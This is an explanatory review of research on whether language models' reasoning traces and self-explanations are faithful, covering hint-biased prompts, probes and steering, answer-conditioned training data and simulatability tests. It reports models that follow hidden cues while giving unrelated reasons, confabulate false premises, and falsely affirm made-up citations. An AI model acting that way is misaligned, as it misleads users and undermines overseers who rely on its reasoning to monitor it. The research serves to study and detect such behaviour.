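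Cushman calls rationalization a "useful fiction", defending its effects rather than its accuracy. Rationalization could also be useful to a model when its quick answer draws on knowledge that its written reasoning then spells out, since the model can use that knowledge later in the conversation. However, the benefit would not last beyond that conversation.

### Biased prompts, altered traces and reversed questions

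In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an experiment on language models similar to Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study. Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). When answering a new question, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position. In their reasoning traces, the models justified their choice in detail without mentioning the pattern. When the biases pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

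The traces failed as explanations because they left out the pattern that had changed the answers. But the experiment doesn't show whether the answers depended on the traces. The pattern might have determined the answer directly, or it might have biased the reasoning that then led to the answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace by altering the trace. They cut it short and asked for the answer immediately, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the early steps, or replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler. On three of eight multiple-choice tests, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time, while on a set of algebra problems it did so more than 60% of the time. Rewording gave no sign that the exact phrasing carried hidden information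 important for accuracy.

If an answer survives such an edit, the model might still have relied on the original text before the edit. A model may have several routes to the same result, so when an experimenter deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12", it can still find the square root of 144 another way, even if it had been using that line. Conversely, Barez and colleagues warn that a model may change its answer because the altered text is unlike anything it would write, and not because the missing step was important.

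Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models' answers often depended less on their reasoning traces, which Barez and colleagues cite as evidence that explanations become less faithful as models grow. The results of Siegel and colleagues seem to conflict with this because the two studies measured different things. A larger model can solve more questions without writing out the steps, so its answers depend less on them, but it may also be better at identifying what influenced its answers.

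Turpin and colleagues had planted a bias in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for rationalization in prompts without a planted bias. They asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" If the two differ in size, exactly one answer should be yes. Some models consistently answered yes to both questions or no to both, and wrote a reasonable-looking argument each time. For instance, when comparing two rivers, a model might give one of them a greater length in its first trace than in its second.

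Arcuschin and colleagues call this *implicit post-hoc rationalization*. They reported it in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. All three models are now old.

Arcuschin and colleagues found that the errors were too systematic to come from random differences in which facts the models recalled. Models leaned towards yes or towards no on questions built from the same template, whereas random lapses of memory should have produced errors in both directions. This suggests that the models settled on an answer first and then found facts to suit it, but a bias in which facts they recalled could also produce the pattern. To learn when an answer formed, researchers had to look inside the models.

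### Reading an answer before the trace begins

As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict something from activations. If a probe can predict the final answer from the activations just before the reasoning trace begins, the model may have a pre-committed answer.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built such probes for five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism. For each kind, the researchers averaged the activations that preceded a "yes" over 500 training questions, did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The probe scores a new question by how closely its activations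 point in the direction of this difference. The probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen "yes" question higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Cox and colleagues also took correct answers and either replaced the trace with three dots or edited it to imply the opposite answer. The figures below are averages over the five models.

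| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | AUC of the probe | Answers changed by removing the trace | Answers changed by a misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Social norms | 86% | 86% | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Plausible sports statements | 72% | 82% | 0.910 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.748 | 6% | 32% |

The models' reasoning on the social questions looks most like rationalization. The probe could predict nearly every answer, reasoning traces did not improve accuracy, and removing them changed almost nothing. The probe did much worse on logical deduction, which suggests that the models often worked out the answer while writing the trace.

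The other two rows show that a trace can affect an answer even when a probe predicts that answer well. On sports questions, the probe predicted answers well even though traces raised accuracy by more than nine points. On anachronism questions, its predictions were almost perfect, yet a misleading trace overturned 68% of the answers. The models seem to have started with an answer to these questions that a trace could still change, but their own traces rarely contradicted it.

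If a model always picks its most probable next token, the prompt determines the trace and the answer. A powerful enough probe could then predict every answer in advance, even if the model reached all of them by long calculation. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, which can't do much of the calculation themselves, but even a simple probe may pick up information that the model doesn't use.

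To test whether the models used what their probes had found, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations at every token the model wrote, a technique called *steering*. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than an equally large change in an unrelated direction. One model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible. After steering, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues call this *confabulation*, where false premises support the new answer. They use *non-entailment* for cases where the premises stayed true but the answer didn't follow from them. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

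The Messi example, which looks like rationalization, wasn't typical. In a random sample of 200 steered traces, an AI judge found that 47 had false premises (confabulation), 40 had a conclusion that didn't follow (non-entailment), and 108 had both. Many of these came from strong steering, which damages a model's reasoning generally. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it directly towards "yes" or "no" instead of changing an earlier commitment. They acknowledge this and leave the mechanism open.

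Cox and colleagues also tested one model trained to reason at length, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even there. They suspect that such models determine more of the answer while generating the trace. One model is too few to establish this, and steering may have had little effect because of a problem with the method.

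Other work finds that a model can commit to an answer partway through writing. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model write a few lines of working before saying whether the sum of four numbers was even. At each token, they calculated the probabilities the model would give to "yes" and "no" if it had to answer at that point. They counted the model as committed once its eventual answer reached at least about 88% of the probability and stayed there. On average, this happened 26 tokens into the response, about 17 tokens before the answer was visible. When the model only had to say which of two sums was larger, it committed after about five tokens. The amount of working the same model uses to reach an answer can therefore differ greatly between problems.

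### Signs of motivated reasoning

A probe can predict a model's answer without showing whether the model had a good reason for it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried to detect one bad reason, which was following a hint. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured option B. They labelled a model's reasoning *motivated* if it chose B only when the hint was present, and *aligned* if it chose B both times. They set aside traces that mentioned the hint, so a reader would have had only ordinary-looking arguments by which to tell the two kinds apart.

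Probes applied before the trace began identified the motivated cases with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. They separated motivated from aligned reasoning about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that was given the whole trace. Probes applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin for the Qwen and Gemma models and a smaller one for Llama.

It is less clear what the early probes detected. A model that is unsure about a question is more likely to change its answer when someone suggests another, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features help cause the behaviour. A model that follows a hint may be reasoning well if the hint is an expert's opinion, since that is evidence. It is at fault if it then gives other reasons and doesn't mention the expert.

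The researchers also trained probes to identify the hinted option at different points in the trace. With an expert's hint, a probe on one layer of the Qwen model was right 99% of the time at the start. Its accuracy fell in the middle of the trace to almost the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% at the end. The model may have returned to the hint when answering, which would fit rationalization. But the hint stayed in the prompt throughout, so the model could have used it at any time in a way the probe missed.

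### How strongly the model already believed its answer

A model with no strong belief about the answer to a question has less to rationalize. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) estimated three small models' beliefs from the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options when it answered without a reasoning trace. They counted a belief as strong when most of the probability was on one option.

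In the study's main example, Mistral-7B answered common-sense questions. When its beliefs were strong, it wrote shorter reasoning traces, with more argument for the chosen answer and less against the alternatives. These traces also supported its original answer more often, whether or not that answer was correct. When its beliefs were weaker, the quality of the reasoning had more effect on its final answer.

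None of this proves bias, because a short trace and an unchanged answer are also appropriate when the question is easy. A better test is to give one model another model's reasoning. Wan and colleagues selected questions where the receiving model's own answer differed from the one the other model's trace supported, and where the trace contained enough information to settle the question. They then checked how often the receiving model adopted the trace's answer.

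| Questions | Writer of the trace | Reader | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Common sense | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| Social situations | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Social situations | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Models with strong beliefs were less likely to follow the reasoning trace, as one would expect if the belief counteracts the trace's influence. Resisting the trace could still be sensible, since a confident model may be right and the trace wrong. But even models with strong beliefs followed the trace in 38% to 51% of cases, so the prior answer influenced the outcome but did not fully determine it.

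Whether a model can answer a question without reasoning helps to explain why studies of different tasks disagree. A model that already knows the answer to a common-sense question can write a reasoning trace to justify it, but it has no such answer to start from when it can't answer a problem directly. Consistent with this, among the traces that Shen and colleagues' annotators labelled, those on knowledge-heavy questions were more often unfaithful.

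### Whether reasoning traces are explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace is not an explanation of a model's answer unless someone has checked it by other means. They require the answer to depend on the steps in the trace, and the trace to include all the critical causes of the answer, though it need not describe every internal operation. They also expect the reasoning to be sound, although they acknowledge that a trace can faithfully describe bad reasoning.

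They doubt that current models can meet this standard reliably, because a model runs many processes in parallel but a trace is a single sequence of sentences. For example, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining several processes, including one that worked from the approximate sizes of the numbers. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

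Many researchers nonetheless rely on traces. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify extracts from 1,000 recent papers on the subject, and found that 217 of the papers based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that traces reflect what the model computed. In medical AI, 14 of 35 papers did.

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that even "rationalization" credits a model with too much self-examination. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, it produces more text in the same way that it produced the answer, without consulting a record of its parameters or activations. Sarkar proposes the word *exoplanation* for an account that comes from outside the process it describes. Sarkar thinks exoplanations can still be useful, since arguments for and against an answer can help a user judge it. But they can also mislead users. When a New York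 lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real, it said they were, although it had made them up.

Sarkar's warning is sound, but "cannot" is too strong. Language models usually compute each new token using internal values from earlier tokens, so an explanation written in the same conversation can draw on some of the computation behind the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether models use this information to describe themselves. An explanation could also be accurate without this information, just as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects would have been right if the best stockings had really been softer.

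The main reply to Barez and colleagues is that models often need their traces to solve hard problems. On Wan and colleagues' algebra questions with five options, the three models got 22% to 29% right when answering directly, where guessing would give about 20%. With traces they got 34% to 53%. The models could hardly have been rationalizing correct answers they already had, because they mostly got the questions wrong without a trace.

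Better scores don't prove that the models reasoned in the way the words suggest. Barez and colleagues mention experiments in which models solved more problems after writing meaningless filler, apparently because the extra tokens allowed more computation. But extra computation can't explain the whole effect, because small edits that made the reasoning traces misleading changed many answers in Cox and colleagues' experiment.

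Barez and colleagues accept that traces may be part of the computation on complex tasks, and suggest testing faithfulness task by task. They also support using traces to monitor models, because a trace can reveal a harmful plan even if it leaves out much else. A model that has to write down a complicated plan to carry it out has less opportunity to hide it.

The disagreement is partly about which kind of faithfulness matters. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer, since the omission may only make it incomplete. One of its tests replaces each trace judged unfaithful for not mentioning a hint with three dots, and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. Such a change is evidence that the answer depended on the trace, but it doesn't identify the cause that the trace left out.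 For example, if a loan applicant's postcode determined which reasons went into the trace, knowing that the trace was necessary does little to explain why the model turned down the loan.

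## Reasoning traces written with the answer in view

Researchers usually have to infer whether a model already had an answer when it began to reason. In one common way of making training data, they know it did because they put the answer in the prompt. Developers use this method to teach models to reason because examples of reasoning are much scarcer than verified answers. A textbook, for instance, may print the answers to its exercises without the working. The developers give a model a question and its answer, ask for a reasoning trace that connects the two, and then train the same model or another one on the trace.

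### The rationalization step in STaR

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this method. The researchers showed GPT-J, a very small model by today's standards, about ten worked examples, then had it write a short rationale and an answer for each of thousands of questions. They kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer, trained the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model.

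This loop eventually stalled because the model learned nothing from questions it kept getting wrong. For those questions, the researchers marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model for a rationale leading to it, which they called "rationalization". They removed the hint before training, so the training examples read as if the model had reached the answer unaided.

The extra examples helped on common-sense questions. GPT-J scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% with rationales it had written unaided, and 72.5% with rationalized ones added. The extra examples made little difference on school mathematics, where GPT-J scored 10.1% without them and 10.7% with them.

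Some of the rationales that Zelikman and colleagues collected did not explain their answers. Asked what small thing a singer had after catching a foot on a wire, the model wrote that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble, and concluded "stumble". In another case, it wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then concluded that a man waiting for his wife was at the train station. Both answers count as correct, so a filter that checks only answers would keep both rationales.

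### What a visible answer changes

A model that can see the question *Q* and the answer *A* draws its reasoning trace *R* from P(*R* | *Q*, *A*). The trained model will have only the question, so it must draw from P(*R* | *Q*).

Suppose a model is asked how many pens are in 17 boxes of 24. If it has already seen the answer, 408, it can begin its reasoning trace with that number. It can also use a rough estimate that happens to be close, leave out every method that would have failed, and present a comparison with the given answer as an independent check. A model that hasn't seen the answer might do any of these things by luck, but not reliably.

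Selecting traces by their answers doesn't have to cause this problem. A developer can let the model attempt the question many times without the answer and keep the attempts that end in 408. By Bayes' rule, the traces that remain have the distribution

P(*R* | *Q*) × P(*A* | *Q*, *R*) / P(*A* | *Q*).

Each trace then appears as often as the model would write it unaided, weighted by how often it leads to the right answer. This is also a distribution of traces given the question and the answer, but the model wrote every trace without seeing the answer. Giving a model the answer and asking it to argue towards it can produce quite different text.

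Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for the same 935 mathematics problems, once without the answer and once with the answer and a request to reach it. The researchers kept only correct traces and trained a copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1% on a standard mathematics test, and the other scored 78.9%. On harder competition problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%. Cutting the traces written without the answer to the length of the others barely changed the result. On multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, which require less derivation, the two copies did not differ reliably.

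The second copy also stated its final answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the copy trained on blind traces. Training on rationalizations had apparently taught it to write as if it had been shown the answer, even when it had not.

A model also expresses less doubt when it can see the solution. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a DeepSeek model 100 problems that it usually got wrong. Without the solution, it used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 183 times per response. With a full solution in the prompt, it used them about 9 times, and its average response shrank from 13,054 tokens to 1,873. Training the model on 800 correct responses written with the solution in view cut its score on a competition test from 54.8% to 20.2%, while training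 on 800 correct responses written without it left the score at 51.0%. This is an extreme case, because a full solution reveals far more than a final answer.

Showing a model the answer can still help when it would rarely find the answer alone. *Answer-Conditioned Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Few-Shot Industrial Vision with Small VLMs* (2026) describes a task of grading material by particle size from images. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 24.1% of the time. A small model trained on Gemini's unaided reasoning, mistakes included, scored 57.4%. It scored 75.2% when trained on the correct labels alone, and 77.8% when trained on reasoning written by a model that could see the correct label. GPT-J was also a weak model with much to gain. When Lee and colleagues repeated the STaR step with the much stronger Qwen3-8B, adding rationalized traces for the problems it had failed lowered its score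 from 95.2% to 91.2%.

### Three measures of dependence on the answer

A drop in accuracy after training reveals a problem with a set of traces, but it doesn't identify which traces depended on the answer, or how. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, propose three scores for this. Two short traces for the pen problem show how they work:

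- Forward: "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408."
- Backward: "The total is 408, because 17 boxes of 24 pens make 408 pens."

*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's words that the trace repeats. Common function words and words already in the question don't count, and rare words count for more. If the answer is "408 pens", only "408" counts, because "pens" is already in the question. Both traces contain "408", so both score 1, as would any trace that finishes the calculation.

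*Trajectory anchoring* is how much less uncertain a model is about the next token when it can see the answer. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is 0 bits when the model is sure of the next token and 4 bits when 16 tokens are equally likely. The score is the average, over all positions in the trace, of

*H*(next token | *Q*, trace so far) − *H*(next token | *Q*, *A*, trace so far).

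After "The total is", a model that hasn't computed the answer might assign equal probability to 16 numbers, while a model given the answer predicts 408. This is a difference of 4 bits. The difference is about 0 at the second "408", because the trace already contains the number. If the other words are equally predictable either way, the average over the trace's 13 words is 0.31 bits. The forward trace scores close to 0 because being given 408 hardly helps to predict 340 or 68, and those two numbers then determine 408.

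*Probabilistic anchoring* measures how much the trace reveals the answer. An answer with probability *p* has −log₂ *p* bits of surprise, and the score is the fraction of this surprise that reading the trace removes. (For longer answers, Peng and colleagues average the surprise over tokens.) If a model gives 408 a probability of 1/16 before reading anything, the surprise is 4 bits. A trace that stopped after 340 and 68 might raise the probability to 1/2, which leaves 1 bit and gives a score of 0.75. Both finished traces remove nearly all the surprise and score close to 1.

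A high score on the third measure therefore doesn't prove that a trace is a rationalization. Good reasoning should make its answer more likely, and a valid proof reveals its conclusion as completely as a trace that copies it. Peng and colleagues accept this and treat only a disproportionately high score as suspicious. But in the pen problem, the honest calculation already scores almost as high as possible, and only trajectory anchoring separates the two traces.

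### Telling a model to hide the answer

One remedy is to tell the model not to state the answer in its reasoning. For example, *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) gave a Gemini model the correct label for each question and told it not to use "yes", "no" or their synonyms in its explanation.

To test this remedy, Peng and colleagues took 10,000 requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had Qwen3-Max write a polished response to each. The "answers" here are therefore often long texts. Qwen3-4B-Thinking then wrote traces leading to these responses under four sets of instructions, and the researchers scored 5,000 examples of each. The first set asked only for an explanation of the response. The second also forbade the model to reveal or hint at the response. The third was a harsher version of the second, warning that a model that leaked the response would be "severely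 punished by the Almighty Ruler". The fourth asked for an abstract plan before the trace.

The table gives the scores on a scale where 0 is the average for traces written without the response and 50 is the median of the four methods. Qwen3-8B assigned the scores in the last column.

| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Trajectory (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the response | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 49.6 |
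| Hide the response | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Hide it, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 50.4 |
| Plan first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 43.4 |

Telling the model to hide the response slightly reduced word overlap but raised trajectory anchoring by about a tenth. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking for it. A model told to hide a response may likewise have to keep track of it. The researchers suggest testing this inside a model, for example by measuring its attention to the response, but leave that to future work.

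The trajectory score may rise simply because a trace holds the answer back, even if the model relied on the answer no more than before. Seeing the answer adds little once the trace has given it away, as with the second "408", so holding it back keeps it informative for longer. The score must also measure something else, since planning first lowered both overlap and trajectory anchoring.

The increase is also uncertain. It nearly vanished when Qwen3-8B did the scoring. The lexical scores in that analysis are identical to the first set, which suggests that Qwen3-8B rescored the same traces. Two other variants with suppression in their labels scored slightly below the plain instruction. An earlier version of the work used a different measure, based on how uncertainty varied along the trace. When the researchers recalibrated that measure against blind traces, the increase was no longer robust.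 They had good reasons to replace the measure, because it was sensitive to length and did not compare predictions with and without the answer. But they replaced it after it had stopped supporting the claim, so I would want to see the result replicated on new traces.

In mathematics, an instruction to delay the answer did help. When Lee and colleagues told the model to derive the answer from scratch and reveal it only at the end, accuracy after training was 90.7%, compared with 78.9% when they asked it to argue towards the answer. Two more neutral instructions, with the answer still visible, led to 93.7% and 94.3%. So most of the damage came from the request to argue towards the answer rather than from seeing it. Telling the model to derive the answer first may have worked better than a ban because it gave the model something to do instead of only something to avoid. The two studies also differ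 in their tasks and measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other.

Word overlap may matter more in mathematics too. Lee and colleagues took 438 traces that stated the answer in the first fifth of the text and deleted only the line where it first appeared, typically about 1.4% of the trace. Accuracy after training rose from 64.2% to 88.8%. Peng and colleagues' trajectory score could easily miss such a line because they calculated it at only five points in each trace.

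### Writing an abstract plan first

Peng and colleagues call their own remedy *structural skeleton-guided reasoning*. The model first writes a skeleton, a numbered list of operations with labels such as planning, inference and evaluation, but without results. For the pen problem, the steps might be to split 24 into easier parts, multiply each part by the number of boxes and add the products. The model then follows the skeleton to write the full trace.

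The answer stays visible during both steps, so even the choice of operations can depend on it. A skeleton for an essay on a policy might include "consider the objections" only because the response rejects the policy. The researchers prove a limit on how much information about the answer can pass through the skeleton, given assumptions about how abstract its lines are. They prove no such limit for the second step, when the model can use the answer again.

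Planning reduced the traces' dependence on the answer but left most of it. Before rescaling, the trajectory score was 2.3 for blind traces, 31.5 for the plain instruction and 22.8 with a plan, so the plan closed about 30% of the gap. The researchers also swapped the visible answer for a different one and measured how much the traces' content words changed. The change was 0.90 for the plain instruction and 0.86 with a plan. Some of this change would happen even without the swap, since a model rarely writes the same trace twice.

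The researchers then trained several models on 100,000 traces written by a much larger Qwen model. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on plain traces, 52.8 with the harsher ban and 56.3 with plans. It reached 59.5 when the researchers first trained the larger model to write good skeletons and traces. Their reported gains of up to 10 points over the bans come from this version. The larger model had no such training when it wrote traces under the bans, so some of the difference may come from better writing rather than less dependence on the answer.

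Training on traces with plans still made the model worse at competition mathematics. Qwen3-8B solved 70.0% of a set of competition problems before this training, 33.3% after training on plain traces, and 44.2% after training on the best version with plans. The training data contained little comparable mathematics, so the loss may not be entirely due to writing the traces with the answer visible.

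### What the measures can detect

All three scores measure how strongly a trace and an answer are connected, but an answer can influence a trace for better or worse. Someone who knows that a theorem is true may search for a proof differently and still find a valid one. Influence also doesn't guarantee improvement. For example, in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), showing models a solution changed their next-token predictions at all three sizes tested, but reliably helped only the smallest model choose a better way forward after a mistake.

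Peng and colleagues call traces authentic reasoning if they score low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring, as 54.8% of the traces with plans do, compared with 38.0% of the plain ones. However, "low" means below 50 on a scale whose midpoint comes from the methods being compared. A trace that scores below 50 depends less on the answer than is typical in this experiment, but it may still not derive anything.

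Two AI judges also rated 500 traces for how answer-driven they seemed. Both gave the lowest ratings to traces from the specially trained writer, but they disagreed about the effect of the ban on revealing the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 rated traces written under the ban slightly more answer-driven than plain ones (3.59 against 3.56), and GPT-5.4 rated them slightly less so (4.38 against 4.48).

Planting a *wrong* answer gives clearer evidence. No sound calculation leads from 17 boxes of 24 pens to 418, so a trace that gets there must contain a false step. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) plants wrong answers to test models that write training signals for other models, because a model deriving its answer should largely ignore a planted one. Models set up to see the answer reproduced the planted one about four to five times as often as models whose prompts had no place for it. *One Symptom,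 Three Levers* (2026) describes another approach, in which developers show a model the answer without the problem. Whatever the model can then predict comes from the answer alone, and developers can subtract it from the training signal.

All these methods need someone who can supply or withhold the answer. That is easy when the answer is in the prompt, but impossible when the model learned it in training or, as probing experiments suggest sometimes happens, settled on it internally before writing. A researcher could still calculate the three scores using the model's final answer as *A*, but the result could be badly misleading. Suppose Kimi-K2 had learned in training that the Federal Reserve's rate would reach 5.0%, and used that figure when it wrote its "forecast" from 2005. Adding 5.0% to the prompt would hardly change its predictions, because they would already reflect that figure. Its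 trajectory score would therefore be close to 0, the same as for a model that had worked out the forecast without having seen the answer.

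## Testing self-explanations by what they predict

An observer can test a model's explanation of its own answer without knowing when that answer became fixed. If the explanation is faithful, reading it should help the observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

### An early negative result

In 2023 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied this test to language models, calling it *counterfactual simulatability*. They measured how accurate predictions were when the predictor had the explanation. This accuracy alone doesn't measure how much the explanation helped, because a predictor may guess many of the answers without it.

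*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions made with and without explanations. The researchers asked two small models yes-or-no questions on 12 subjects, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. GPT-4 saw ten of a model's answers to similar questions, then predicted the probability that the model would answer "yes" to a new one. In some conditions, each of the ten answers came with an explanation. The explanation was the model's own reasons, a similar question that it had answered differently, or a list of influential words, which the researchers found by two methods.

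None of the four methods reliably beat the control. Without explanations, GPT-4's average error (0 is perfect) was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it was 0.09 to 0.10 for the first and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second. Ten people who made predictions for a sample of the questions also did no better overall with explanations.

GPT-4 could use a good explanation when given one. Mills and colleagues also built an artificial model that followed a simple weighted formula. Telling GPT-4 the weights cut its error from 0.54 to 0.16, and even a vague description of the formula cut it to 0.30. The real models' explanations were therefore probably uninformative, although GPT-4 already had ten real answers, which left less for the explanations to add. The real models had only 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

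### Normalized simulatability gain

A much larger study reached a more favourable result. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets describe people, and the model must predict something about them, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. The seventh contains dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

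Outside the dilemmas, the two questions in a pair describe cases from the real data that differ in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. The questions need to be similar because a distant follow-up tests something other than the explanation. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader can't learn the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight from even a perfect explanation of the first answer.

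Five language models acted as predictors. Each saw the first question, the tested model's answer and the second question, and predicted the answer to the second question both with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues then calculated the *normalized simulatability gain*:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30. In 1,000 predictions, errors fall from 300 to 210. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30, because it removes the same share of a smaller number of errors. A gain of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they did not change accuracy, and a negative gain means that they lowered it.

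All 18 models had positive gains, from 11% to 37%. The table shows five of them, including the lowest and the highest.

| Tested model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

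Larger models had higher gains within the Qwen family, but a Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters had the highest gain overall. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason had no clear effect.

The gain varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where every Gemma model's explanations made predictions significantly worse. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%.

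The gain also depends on which model reads the explanation. Averaged over the tested models, Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a predictor rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalized gain of 34%. Gemini 3 Flash started higher, at 79.4%, and rose to 84.2%, a normalized gain of 23%.

Some of the improvement came from correcting a bias in the predictors. When a tested model's answer stayed the same from one question to the next, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. Almost any confident explanation, even one that cites the wrong reasons, might reduce this error by making the first answer look well supported.

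### Explanations that mislead every predictor

All five predictors were wrong for between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but their count includes any case that the predictors would also have got wrong without the explanation, so the explanations may not have caused all the errors.

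In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it should have continued and killed the four women under the same principle, but it chose to swerve and kill the men. A rule of sparing the women would have predicted both choices, but GPT-5.2 didn't give that reason. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

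Hidden preferences of this kind don't seem to account for most misleading explanations. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two people being compared differed in education or occupation, but no more common if they differed in race, sex or age. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter to the task.

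A model can also be hard to predict because it doesn't always answer the same question the same way. To measure this effect, the researchers questioned two of the models repeatedly. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, whereas real predictors given its explanations achieved 35.6%. Inconsistency therefore explains some of the shortfall, but less than half.

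### Traces, highlighted sentences and human readers

The form of an explanation can matter as much as who wrote it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave GPT-5-mini a passage, a question about it and a small model's answer, then asked it to predict the small model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each type of explanation raised the share of answers GPT-5-mini predicted exactly, across three tested models and 1,204 question pairs.

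| Type of explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text from the passage, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or short phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Better prose clearly wasn't what GPT-5-mini needed. A stilted template that quoted the influential sentence helped far more than GPT-4o-mini's fluent rewording.

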